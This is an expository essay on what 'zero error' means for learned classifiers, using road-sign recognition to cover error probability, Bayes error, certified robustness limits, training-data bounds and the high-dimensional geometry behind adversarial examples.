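# Zero-error performance and the limits of verification for learned systems

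## What it means for a classifier to make no errors

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is the software in a car that labels a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit 50". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas whose numbers a computer adjusts, using many labelled examples, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the rule that such a network ends up following, so it is hard to tell in advance which inputs it will label incorrectly. Zero-error performance is the goal of having no such inputs, and verification is the attempt to establish that a classifier has met it.

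The best classifiers now make almost no errors on the best-known road-sign benchmark, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of 43 kinds of sign. The system in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) made 68 errors on 12,569 test images, and humans made about twice as many. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence* (2025) reported a test accuracy of 100%, assuming that something else had already located the sign in the picture. That result applies only to GTSRB's photographs. On TS-1M, a newer and much larger collection with 454 kinds of sign from around the world, the best accuracy in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is 97.0%, which leaves about 7,000 errors among 233,611 test images.

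### The error set and the error probability

Suppose a road-sign classifier receives a square colour image, 224 pixels on a side, cropped around a single sign, and returns one of 43 labels. Write f(x) for the label it returns on image x, and c(x) for the correct label, meaning the sign that really stood in front of the camera. The error set E contains every image on which the two disagree:

E = { x : f(x) ≠ c(x) }

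(The definition takes for granted that the image settles which sign was there. With a sign half under snow, it may not.)

E stays the same once training ends. How often the car runs into it depends on the road. An input distribution D gives, for each image, the chance that it is the next one the camera delivers. The error probability is the total chance of all the images in E:

error probability = sum of D(x) over all x in E

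Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, define the same quantity and call D the operational profile, a software engineering term for how often each input occurs in use. They note that test accuracy estimates the error probability only if the test images represent that use. Training images often don't, because the people who collect them try to cover every category evenly, while some categories appear on roads more often than others.

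Software engineers long ago built this dependence into their definition of reliability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the standard definition, which is the chance of failure-free operation over a specified period in a specified environment. The same program can therefore be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. In the TS-1M results for signs, for example, ResNet50, a standard image network, mislabels 7.4% of the whole test set but 12.3% of the crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the size at which distant signs tend to appear. The two figures differ only because the mix of images differs, since the network and its error set are the same in both.

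### Why nobody can check every image

The direct way to rule out errors would be to run the classifier on every possible image and compare its labels with the correct ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256^150,528 possible images, or about 10^362,507. If there were one computer for every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10^80), and each had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10^107 images.

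Almost all of these images are coloured noise, which has no correct label and which no camera will ever produce. Even the sensible images are too numerous to list. If each value in one photograph of a stop sign can stay the same or move up or down by a single step, a change too small for anyone to see, there are about 3^150,528 variants, or 10^71,820, all showing the same stop sign. Any claim about all of them has to rest on an argument about the whole set at once.

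### Four claims that share a name

People use "zero error" for at least four different things.

One meaning of "no errors" is that someone tested the classifier on a finite set of images and found no wrong labels. The 100% accuracy on GTSRB is a claim of this kind.

Another meaning is zero error probability, where an image drawn from a stated input distribution has zero chance of falling in E. This is a much stronger claim, since it covers photographs nobody has taken yet.

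A classifier can also have an error-free region, which is a stated set of images in which it mislabels none. The set needs an exact description, such as "every image that differs from this photograph by at most one step per value". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of an annual competition for verifiers, which are programs that try to prove such claims. Each task combines a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs must have, and a time limit. In one group of tasks, the goal is to show that the network misclassifies no image in the given set. Another group covers the whole bounded state space of some simple control problems, so the region does not have to be small, though these problems have between two and six input values instead of 150,528.

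The last claim is that the classifier makes no dangerous errors, though it may make harmless ones. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) assigns every possible confusion between two signs a severity from 0 to 2. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is a 2 because it may lead to a serious accident, while reading a pedestrian crossing as a school crossing is a 0. These ratings require judgment, and not all of them are obvious. Reading a stop sign as "go right" is a 0 in the table for GTSRB, and reading one as "front or right" is a 1 on a second dataset, but a driver approaching a busy junction might rate both higher.

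### Which claims imply which

The claims are easy to compare because there are only finitely many digital images. A clean test means that E contains none of the tested images, a zero error probability means that E contains none of the images that have any chance of turning up in use, and an error-free region means that E contains none of the images in that region. One of these claims guarantees another exactly when its set of images contains the other's. The claim about dangerous errors, read as a claim about use, means that the dangerous part of E contains none of the images that can turn up on the road.

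Zero error probability therefore implies that no dangerous error occurs on the same roads. It also implies an error-free test if the test images come from those roads, and an error-free region if the region contains only images that can occur there. Without these conditions, both inferences fail. For example, a classifier could always be right in Germany but mislabel every American speed-limit sign, which is a white rectangle with black text. Its error probability in Germany would be zero, but it would make many errors in a test on American photographs and in the region "all images of speed-limit signs".

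An error-free region implies the other claims only if it includes every image tested, or every image the car will encounter. For example, a classifier that answers "speed limit 50" to everything is right on every image of a 50 sign, so it has an error-free region around any such photograph. But if the 43 signs are equally common, its error probability is 42/43, or about 98%. It will fail almost any test, and it will dangerously classify a 20 sign as a 50. Zhao and colleagues give the same example with animals in their reliability paper, where a classifier that always answers "dogs" is perfectly robust but unreliable.

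A clean test implies none of the other three. A lookup table that stores the test images with their correct labels, and answers "speed limit 120" to any other image, passes the test perfectly and is useless on the road. A network that hasn't memorized the test can also have errors that the test misses. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to decide which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then found errors by starting from a point and moving it along its own sphere in whatever direction made the network do worse. The network's output varies continuously, so a clearly wrong point is surrounded by a small patch of other wrong points. The error probability was therefore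 above zero, but too low for errors to show up in 20 million random samples.

Software engineers have long made a similar distinction. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the fact that a program without faults cannot fail. A record of runs without failure does not prove that a program has no faults, but it does raise confidence that there are none, by an amount that has to be worked out.

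The absence of dangerous errors doesn't imply any of the other claims either. If a classifier's only fault is to read "school crossing" as "cycles crossing", its error probability is above zero wherever school crossing signs appear. It also makes an error on any test set, and in any region, that includes such a sign. In tests on Gao and colleagues' second dataset, two of their three networks made no severe errors but 19 minor ones each. When Gao and colleagues made small, deliberate changes to the test images (adversarial examples), the same two networks made 26 and 40 severe errors.

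### When the road changes

Distribution shift occurs when inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training and test data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the images change but the right answer for each image does not, as when the car gets a new camera or the first snow falls. In label shift, the mix of signs changes, as when a car leaves town for the motorway. In concept shift, the right answer for a given image changes. For example, a red ring around the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany but 50 miles per hour in Britain, so a classifier that reports the limit in kilometres per hour for German signs gives the wrong limit in Britain. Covariate and label shift change only how often the car encounters E, while concept shift changes E itself, even though the network's parameters stay the same.

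Accuracy can drop substantially when a classifier is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. In *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a classifier trained on GTSRB scored 99.9% on GTSRB, 77.1% on another road-sign set, CATERED, and 89.4% and 87.4% on two versions of the paper's own synthetic set. In the TS-1M experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a ResNet50 whose road-sign training included no images from GTSRB or any other German source scored 94.9% on GTSRB. The network that scored 100% in the 2025 result has the same design, but the comparison is loose because the TS-1M network had to work with 454 categories instead of 43.

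*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that low risk on the training distribution does not always imply low risk on a new one. The two distributions must be related in some way. If the correct labels stay the same, a claim of zero error probability is guaranteed to survive a shift only if the new road brings no image that was impossible on the old one. This is harder to check than to state. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that correct labels often arrive late or not at all once a system is in use, so operators watch the inputs for changes instead, but a change in the inputs doesn't show what has happened to the model's performance.

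### Average case and worst case

The error probability is an average, so an error that occurs once in ten billion of the car's images adds almost nothing to it. A classifier fails a worst-case standard if it is wrong on even one image in a given set, however unlikely that image is.

Improving a classifier's average performance can worsen its worst-case performance. In a second experiment on the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network from settings at which it provably made no errors, then kept training it. The average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 training steps a search could find errors. Training had improved the network's scores on typical points while introducing errors on points too rare to show up in the average. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*,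 propose a compromise in which the classifier has to withstand most small changes to an input but not all of them. This is easier to achieve, but a classifier that meets this standard can still make errors.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers speed-limit recognition in cars, contains both kinds of requirement. It sets averages, requiring the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance driven and at least 80% on each of three types of road. It also requires the system to recognise every sign that shows a number, provided that the sign is undamaged and uncovered, the camera has a clear view of it for at least a second, and there is no fog, heavy rain or snow. This second requirement reads like a claim about an error-free region, described in words instead of pixel values. However, manufacturers demonstrate compliance through test procedures and documentation,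 so their evidence is closer to a clean test.

Each of the four claims leaves a different question open. If a classifier makes no errors on a test, we still need to know how large its error probability could be, and how many more test images it would take to bring that upper limit down to a level acceptable in a car. Zero error probability may be impossible for any classifier, because a photograph may not contain enough information to determine its label. Showing that a region is error-free requires a proof covering about 10^71,820 images, and even then it's unclear whether the region resembles what actually happens to signs on a road. If the aim is only to avoid dangerous errors, the open question is what the classifier has to give up to be certain of avoiding them.

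## Errors that no classifier can avoid

The definition of the error set assumes that every image has one correct label, but a camera can produce images that don't. Suppose a distant speed-limit sign fills only a few pixels, and signs reading 50, 60 and 80 can all produce the same pixels. If 70% of the signs that produce this image read 50, 20% read 60 and 10% read 80, a classifier does best by answering "50", and it will still be wrong 30% of the time. A larger network or more training can't help, because the classifier receives the same image in all three cases.

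Bayes error is the lowest error probability that any classifier can reach with the given input. It is the expected value, over all inputs, of 1 minus the probability of the likeliest label:

Bayes error = sum of D(x) × (1 − max_k P(k | x)) over all x

D(x) is again the chance that x is the next image, and P(k | x) is the probability that the correct label is k when the image is x. The smudge contributes D(x) × 0.3 to the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) uses an equivalent definition. A classifier reaches the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can have, by choosing the most likely label for every image. If every image has only one possible label, the Bayes error is zero and a perfect classifier exists, even if nobody knows how to build it.

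### What "irreducible" means

Suppose a sensor returns a single number instead of an image, and the signs it reads are of two equally common kinds, A and B. The readings are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of −1 for A signs and +1 for B signs. A classifier that picks the more likely label chooses A below zero and B above it. It mislabels a B sign when noise pushes the reading more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. A signs have the same error rate by symmetry, so the Bayes error is 15.9%.

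If the sensor takes a second reading of the same sign, with independent noise, the average of the two still has mean −1 or +1, but its standard deviation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Zero is now 1.41 standard deviations from each mean, and the Bayes error falls to 7.9%. With n independent readings the distance is √n standard deviations, so nine readings give a Bayes error of 0.13%, and 36 give about one in a billion.

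The second reading helps this much only because the noise in the two readings is independent. If the noise had a correlation of 0.9, the second reading would lower the Bayes error only to 15.2%. Two photographs of a snow-covered sign taken a moment apart are closer to the correlated case, because the same snow hides the same digits in both.

Bayes error depends on both the task and the sensor. Zhang and Sun, like many others, call it irreducible, which is true in the sense that no classifier can get below 15.9% using one reading, but a second reading halves the error. An engineer can also lower it by fitting a sharper camera, or raise it by accident, for example by shrinking the images to save computing time.

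### Do photographs have definite labels?

The Bayes error for real photographs is hard to determine. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) notes that calculating it exactly is almost always intractable, because this requires full knowledge of the distribution. The paper instead trains generative models on standard benchmarks and computes the Bayes error for the synthetic images they produce. Some classifiers came very close to the optimum on these images, but the optimum for real photographs may differ.

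An upper limit on the Bayes error is easier to find. *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems* (2018) points out that the Bayes error can be no larger than the error of any existing classifier, provided that the test set is appropriate. The 100% accuracy on GTSRB therefore suggests that the Bayes error is close to zero for photographs like GTSRB's, but it is little evidence about signs covered by snow.

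Mistakes in the labels complicate such comparisons. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked people to check them. It estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, on average. A photograph can be unambiguous even if its label is wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels in a set of easily distinguished cat and dog photographs are swapped at random. A classifier could still identify every animal correctly, but no classifier could have an error probability below 3% when measured against those labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a mathematical version of this case, in which the two classes never overlap but each label flips with a fixed probability.

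Another approach is to ask many people to label the same image and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) used this to estimate the Bayes error directly for tasks with two labels. If a share η of the votes on an image goes to one label, the best guess is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). The estimate is the average of this probability over all the images, and it can be computed without the images themselves.

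CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 47 to 63 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. Ushio and colleagues grouped the categories into animals and everything else, then used these labels to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. Their estimate was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer (a common type of image network), which was 0.05%, or five mistakes in 10,000 images. The estimated minimum was therefore above an error rate that a classifier had already achieved. The limited number of labels per image can't explain this, because Ushio and colleagues prove that this limit biases the estimate downwards.

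Their explanation is that the two sets of labels come from different tasks. The original CIFAR-10 labels in effect describe the full-size photographs, while the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions. The annotators disagreed about small images whose original labels the network could still recover, so their votes measured how much people could make out, which was less than the information in the pixels. When Ushio and colleagues rescaled the votes to fit the original labels, the estimates became far more reasonable.

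In a companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) concede that Bayes error may seem irrelevant to datasets that give each image a single definite label, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. They answer that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that more than a third of CIFAR-10 images received uncertain labels in CIFAR-10H. The point about lost information is right, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because one dissenting vote among about 50 is enough to make a label "uncertain". If every image were clear and annotators slipped 1% of the time, about 39% of the images would still have at least one dissenting vote (1 − 0.99^50).

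Ushio and colleagues say that the classes in real datasets are often well separated, and the Vision Transformer's five mistakes are consistent with that. So the Bayes error of a tidy benchmark is probably very small. But a car also has to read signs that are far away, dirty or half hidden, and some of those images don't contain enough information to identify the sign.

### How requiring robustness raises the minimum

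So far the classifier only has to label the image it receives. Zhang and Sun ask what happens if it must also give the same correct label to every image within a perturbation radius ε of that image. They measure the change by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so the requirement covers images in which no value changes by more than ε.

Suppose the label from the sensor with one reading must stay the same under any change of up to 0.5 in that reading. The best dividing line is still at zero, but a B sign now counts as correct only if its reading is above 0.5, since a change could push a smaller reading across the line. 69.1% of B signs meet this condition, so the lowest possible error rate rises from 15.9% to 30.9%.

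Zhang and Sun's general argument has two steps:

1. Robustness makes each input impose its label on all its neighbours. Over the whole distribution, this has the same effect as blurring each class across the perturbation radius (mathematically, a convolution). Blurring can never lower the Bayes error, because it mixes inputs that have different likeliest labels. In one of their two-dimensional test problems, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, and in another from 5.39% to 9.66%.
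2. Inputs near the boundary between two classes can't be robust at all, because a small change carries them across it. Counting these as errors brings the minimum in the first problem to 14.28%.

Even when every input has a definite label, and the Bayes error is therefore zero, the lowest error under the robustness requirement can be above zero if two classes touch. If every pair of classes is more than 2ε apart, the neighbourhoods of differently labelled inputs never overlap, and a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that allows a little overlap. Suppose each class has a set that its inputs fall outside with probability at most δ, and its inputs fall within 2ε of the other classes' sets with probability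 at most γ. Then the classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest set has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

### The 67.49% ceiling

Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and proved robust. They offer this limit as an explanation for slow progress, noting that the best certified result rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

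The ceiling is for a radius of 2/255, which lets each colour value move by at most two of its 255 steps, although their introduction mentions the large accuracy losses at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a best certified accuracy of 65.20% at 2/255, just below the ceiling. However, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) warn in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test set, which inflates the results.

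However, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already exceeded the ceiling, reporting 68.2% at the same radius. It used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, so each certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. The ceiling is meant to apply to every possible classifier, including smoothed ones. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reached 70.7% with the same kind of certificate. Its radius was 0.5 in the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. This covers every change allowed at 2/255, since changing each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 2/255 moves the image a distance of at most 0.435.

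Neither result refutes the ceiling by itself. With 10,000 test images, 68.2% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 67.49%, and the 70.7% comes from just 512 images, so its margin is similar in standard errors. Stronger evidence comes from an uncertified network that Melis and colleagues used to train their certified one. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, the network still labeled 72.41% of the test images correctly at 2/255. That doesn't prove robustness, but the ceiling can hold only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for about 5% of all the images. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 78.2% at an L2 radius of 0.5, but their figure isn't a strict guarantee either, because they estimate how sharply their network's output can change instead of proving a limit.

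Zhang and Sun's estimate of the distribution is probably the weak point. Their theorems require the probability of every possible image, which they estimated for CIFAR-10 with kernel density estimation. This method spreads some probability around each known image and adds up the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the known images cover almost none of the space of possible images. The estimated overlap between cats and dogs therefore depends heavily on how widely the probability is spread, and spreading it too widely creates overlap that real photographs don't have.

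Human performance also gives a reason to doubt the number. A ceiling on every classifier applies to people too, and people can't see a change of two steps in 255. Anyone who recognises the ship in a CIFAR-10 photograph will still recognise it after such a change.

Zhang and Sun are right that robustness can't reduce the lowest possible error and may increase it. The size of the increase depends on how close the classes are, and 67.49% isn't a reliable measure of that. Their companion paper also shows that the lowest possible error falls again if the classifier is allowed to fail on a small share of the changes, which is the compromise Robey and colleagues proposed.

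### Errors caused by too little training data

A classifier can make errors even when the Bayes error is zero, because its training examples didn't rule out every wrong rule. More data reduces this kind of error, and for a simple case we can work out how much is enough.

Let H be a finite set of classifiers, one of which is perfect. The training examples are n independent draws from the input distribution, all correctly labelled, and the learner picks any classifier in H that gets all of them right. We want the chosen classifier's error probability to be at most ε, and we accept a probability δ that unlucky examples lead to a worse choice.

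Take one bad classifier, meaning one whose error probability is above ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad classifiers, where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. The probability that any of them gets everything right is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εn). This is no more than δ when

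n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 on-off settings, so |H| = 2^1000, and let δ be 0.001. The numerator is then about 693 + 7 = 700. For an error probability of one in a thousand (ε = 10^-3), about 700,000 examples are enough. For one in a billion (ε = 10^-9), about 7 × 10^11 are enough. A camera that recorded 30 labelled images a second would take about 740 years to collect that many, and its images wouldn't be independent.

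The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner may need far fewer. For ResNet50, which has about 25 million parameters, the bound is more than 500 billion examples for an error probability of one in a thousand, assuming 32 bits per parameter. Real networks do well after training on a tiny fraction of that because training picks up regularities in the signs, which the bound doesn't take into account.

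Errors in rare situations are harder to avoid. If a particular kind of damaged sign makes up one in a billion images, a training set of a million random images has a 99.9% chance of containing no example of it. The classifier may still label such a sign correctly, but only if what it learned from other signs also applies to it.

More training data and better sensors therefore solve different problems. With the single-reading sensor, even unlimited data leaves an error probability of 15.9%, because no perfect classifier exists. With a camera that always shows the sign clearly, a perfect classifier exists, but the learner may not have enough examples to tell it apart from one that fails once in a billion images.

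## Why errors lie close to most inputs in high dimensions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign may label it "speed limit 50" after an attacker changes a few thousand of its 150,528 colour values by one step each. High accuracy offers little protection against such changes. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of German road signs apart. The typical network labelled 98.5% of the test images correctly, yet a small change could fool it on 77% of them.

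With thousands of dimensions, errors can lie close to most inputs for purely geometric reasons, even when the error probability is one in a million. This is surprising because we might expect such rare errors to be far from ordinary photographs.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, define an input x of class c as having an adversarial example within ε if some input at most ε away from x gets a label other than c. Because the definition compares the new label with the original input's class, it makes sense only for changes too small to alter the right answer. Distances below are L2 unless stated otherwise, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

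### The argument and its premises

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give the geometric argument in a very general form. It has two premises:

1. The input distribution is concentrated, meaning that almost all inputs lie a short distance from any set that contains at least half of the probability.
2. The error set has a probability above zero, and large enough compared with the few inputs that premise 1 leaves out.

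It follows that most inputs lie a short distance from an error.

Mathematicians call the first property concentration of measure, and the standard example is the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, 95% of the surface therefore lies within about 0.09 of the equator, whichever equator we choose. Extending one hemisphere by this small distance covers nearly all of the other.

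The proof uses this property twice. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of them. On the 500-dimensional sphere, α(0.15) is at most 0.23%, according to a bound quoted by Shafahi and colleagues. Suppose a classifier has an error probability of 1%, and at least half of all inputs are farther than 0.15 from every error. Then at most 0.23% of inputs can be farther than 0.15 from that set. Errors make up 1% of inputs, so at least one must lie within 0.15 of the set, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all inputs must therefore lie within 0.15 of an error. Applying the property again, to the inputs within 0.15 of an error, shows that at least 99.77% of all inputs lie within 0.30 of an error.

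The argument doesn't mention how the classifier works, how anyone trained it, or what shape its error set has.

Mahloujifar and colleagues show that the first premise holds for a large group of distributions called normal Lévy families, in which α(b) shrinks at least as fast as k₁e^(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. The distance to an error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. One such family consists of inputs whose n values are all independent, with distance measured as the number of values changed. For 150,528 independent values and an error probability of 1%, their bound implies that an attacker could turn half of all inputs into errors by changing about 890 values, or 0.6% of them. If the error probability were one in a million, changing about 1,480 values would be enough. The attacker may change each value by any amount. The values in a photograph are far from independent, so showing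 that the first premise holds for photographs requires separate evidence.

### Random noise around one photograph

The distance is easiest to calculate for normally distributed noise. Suppose we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each value in a photograph, and the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy versions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. By this theorem, the error set with probability μ that stays farthest from the typical noisy image is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

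It is therefore enough to work out the half-space. If the boundary is at distance t from the photograph, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. It crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−t/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting this equal to μ gives t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The perpendicular part is equally likely to point towards the boundary or away from it, so half of the noisy images are within t of an error. No other error set with the same probability can do better, so for every classifier

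median distance from a noisy image to an error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This distance is 2.33σ when μ is 1%, and 4.75σ when μ is one in a million. The noise itself is much longer because its length depends on the sum of the squares of all its values. In 150,528 dimensions, its typical length is σ × √150,528, or 388σ. Even when μ is one in a million, half of the noisy images are therefore within about an eightieth of the distance the noise moved them from an error. If σ is 0.1, the distance for μ = 1% is 0.233, which is the length of a change of 1/255 to each of about 3,500 values.

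The limit on the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors become rarer. Reducing the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion raises it only from 4.75σ to 6.00σ.

The bound applies to the noisy images, not to the photograph at their center. A classifier that is right on every image within 388σ of the photograph and wrong on all others would mislabel about half of the noisy images, yet the photograph would be 388σ from the nearest error. The formula gives the photograph's exact distance to the nearest error only if the boundary is flat.

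Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how closely their boundaries match a flat one. For several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories), they found the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy versions were misclassified, then searched for the error nearest the clean image. For most images, its distance was close to what a flat boundary predicts. With one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy versions were labeled "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But a different attack found another wrong label at only 0.024, so an error can be much closer than predicted. Errors can also be farther away than the error rate in noise suggests. A network for MNIST digits, trained to resist small changes, classified only 78% of noisy digits correctly,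 compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues made this argument well known with an experiment on two concentric spheres, first published as *Adversarial Spheres*. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one 1.3. The network had passed its test of 20 million random points, yet the nearest error a search could find was on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

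On a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to an error can be at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where μ is now the share of the sphere that the network mislabels. If that share were one in ten million, the limit would be 0.23, so rearranging the errors could not have moved them much farther away. The limit is 0.10 at a 1% error rate, and doubling it requires reducing the rate to fewer than two errors per million points. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets of different sizes, and checked each at several stages. Whenever errors were common enough to measure, the average distance to them was close to this limit, both for a simple network and for one with 29 million parameters.

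The simplest of the three designs shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still misclassify nearby points. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each coordinate by a learned coefficient, adds up the 500 results, and classifies the point as on the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network had 325 coefficients outside that range, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error probability at about 10^-20. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. They don't cancel out for a point that lies mostly along one axis with a badly fitted coefficient, but random sampling practically never produces such a point.

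Given 50 million training points, the same design got all 500 coefficients right and made no errors. The spheres are concentrated, so the first premise still holds, but the second no longer does. A perfect classifier on this task can also be robust. If its boundary lies midway between the spheres, at radius 1.15, it withstands any change shorter than 0.15. On this task, concentration only rules out classifiers that have a low error rate and whose errors are far from most inputs.

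### What if the classifier is perfect?

Shafahi and colleagues do not need the second premise, because their argument holds even if the classifier makes no errors. Images with values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube with one dimension per value. If the classifier assigns class c to at most half of the cube, it assigns other labels to at least half, and concentration of measure implies that nearly every point in the cube is close to a point with one of those other labels.

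The catch is that real images of class c aren't spread evenly over the cube. Let U be the peak density of the class relative to an even spread. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

(This version corrects a misprint in the published theorem, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out.)

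If the class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and more than 99% of its images would have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Two random points in a cube of 150,528 dimensions are typically about 158 apart, so a distance of 1 is a very small change. If the images instead used only half of each value's range, U would be at least 2^150,528. The theorem would still be correct, but it would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 182, which is too large to be useful because it exceeds the typical distance between two random points.

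Shafahi and colleagues also show that the limit depends on more than dimension. Replacing each pixel in every MNIST digit with a block of b × b identical pixels makes both the image and the change needed to fool every possible classifier exactly b times longer, so their ratio stays the same. They then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, even when the networks had trained on attacked images (adversarial training). They attribute the difference at least partly to the photographs being more varied, which lowers U.

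### Are photographs concentrated?

In an early test on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits but is at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than the distribution of digits requires.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. They searched for a set of images that has a given probability and grows as little as possible when extended by the perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, they found a set with a probability of 14.2% that grew to 29.2%, so a classifier with that error set would fail on 29.2% of images under attack. They compared this with a robustly trained classifier from 2018, which had a similar ordinary error rate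 of 12.7% but failed on 53.0% of images under attack. The results for straight-line distance differed even more from the theory. A set with a probability of 5.1% grew only to 5.8% when extended by 0.49, whereas in a strongly concentrated space a short extension would take in most of the images.

A more thorough search might find sets that grow even less, so these numbers probably understate how robust a classifier could be. But they only show that suitable error sets exist, which doesn't imply that anyone knows how to train a network that makes errors only in such a set.

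Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier for photographs must be possible, because people recognise photographs robustly. They prove that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class has almost all of its probability inside a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing, because the formula of Shafahi and colleagues is useless for a class confined to such a small region.) A small volume isn't enough, since two classes might occupy the same small region. If the regions are also well separated, a robust classifier exists, by the theorem on slightly overlapping classes discussed in connection with Bayes error.

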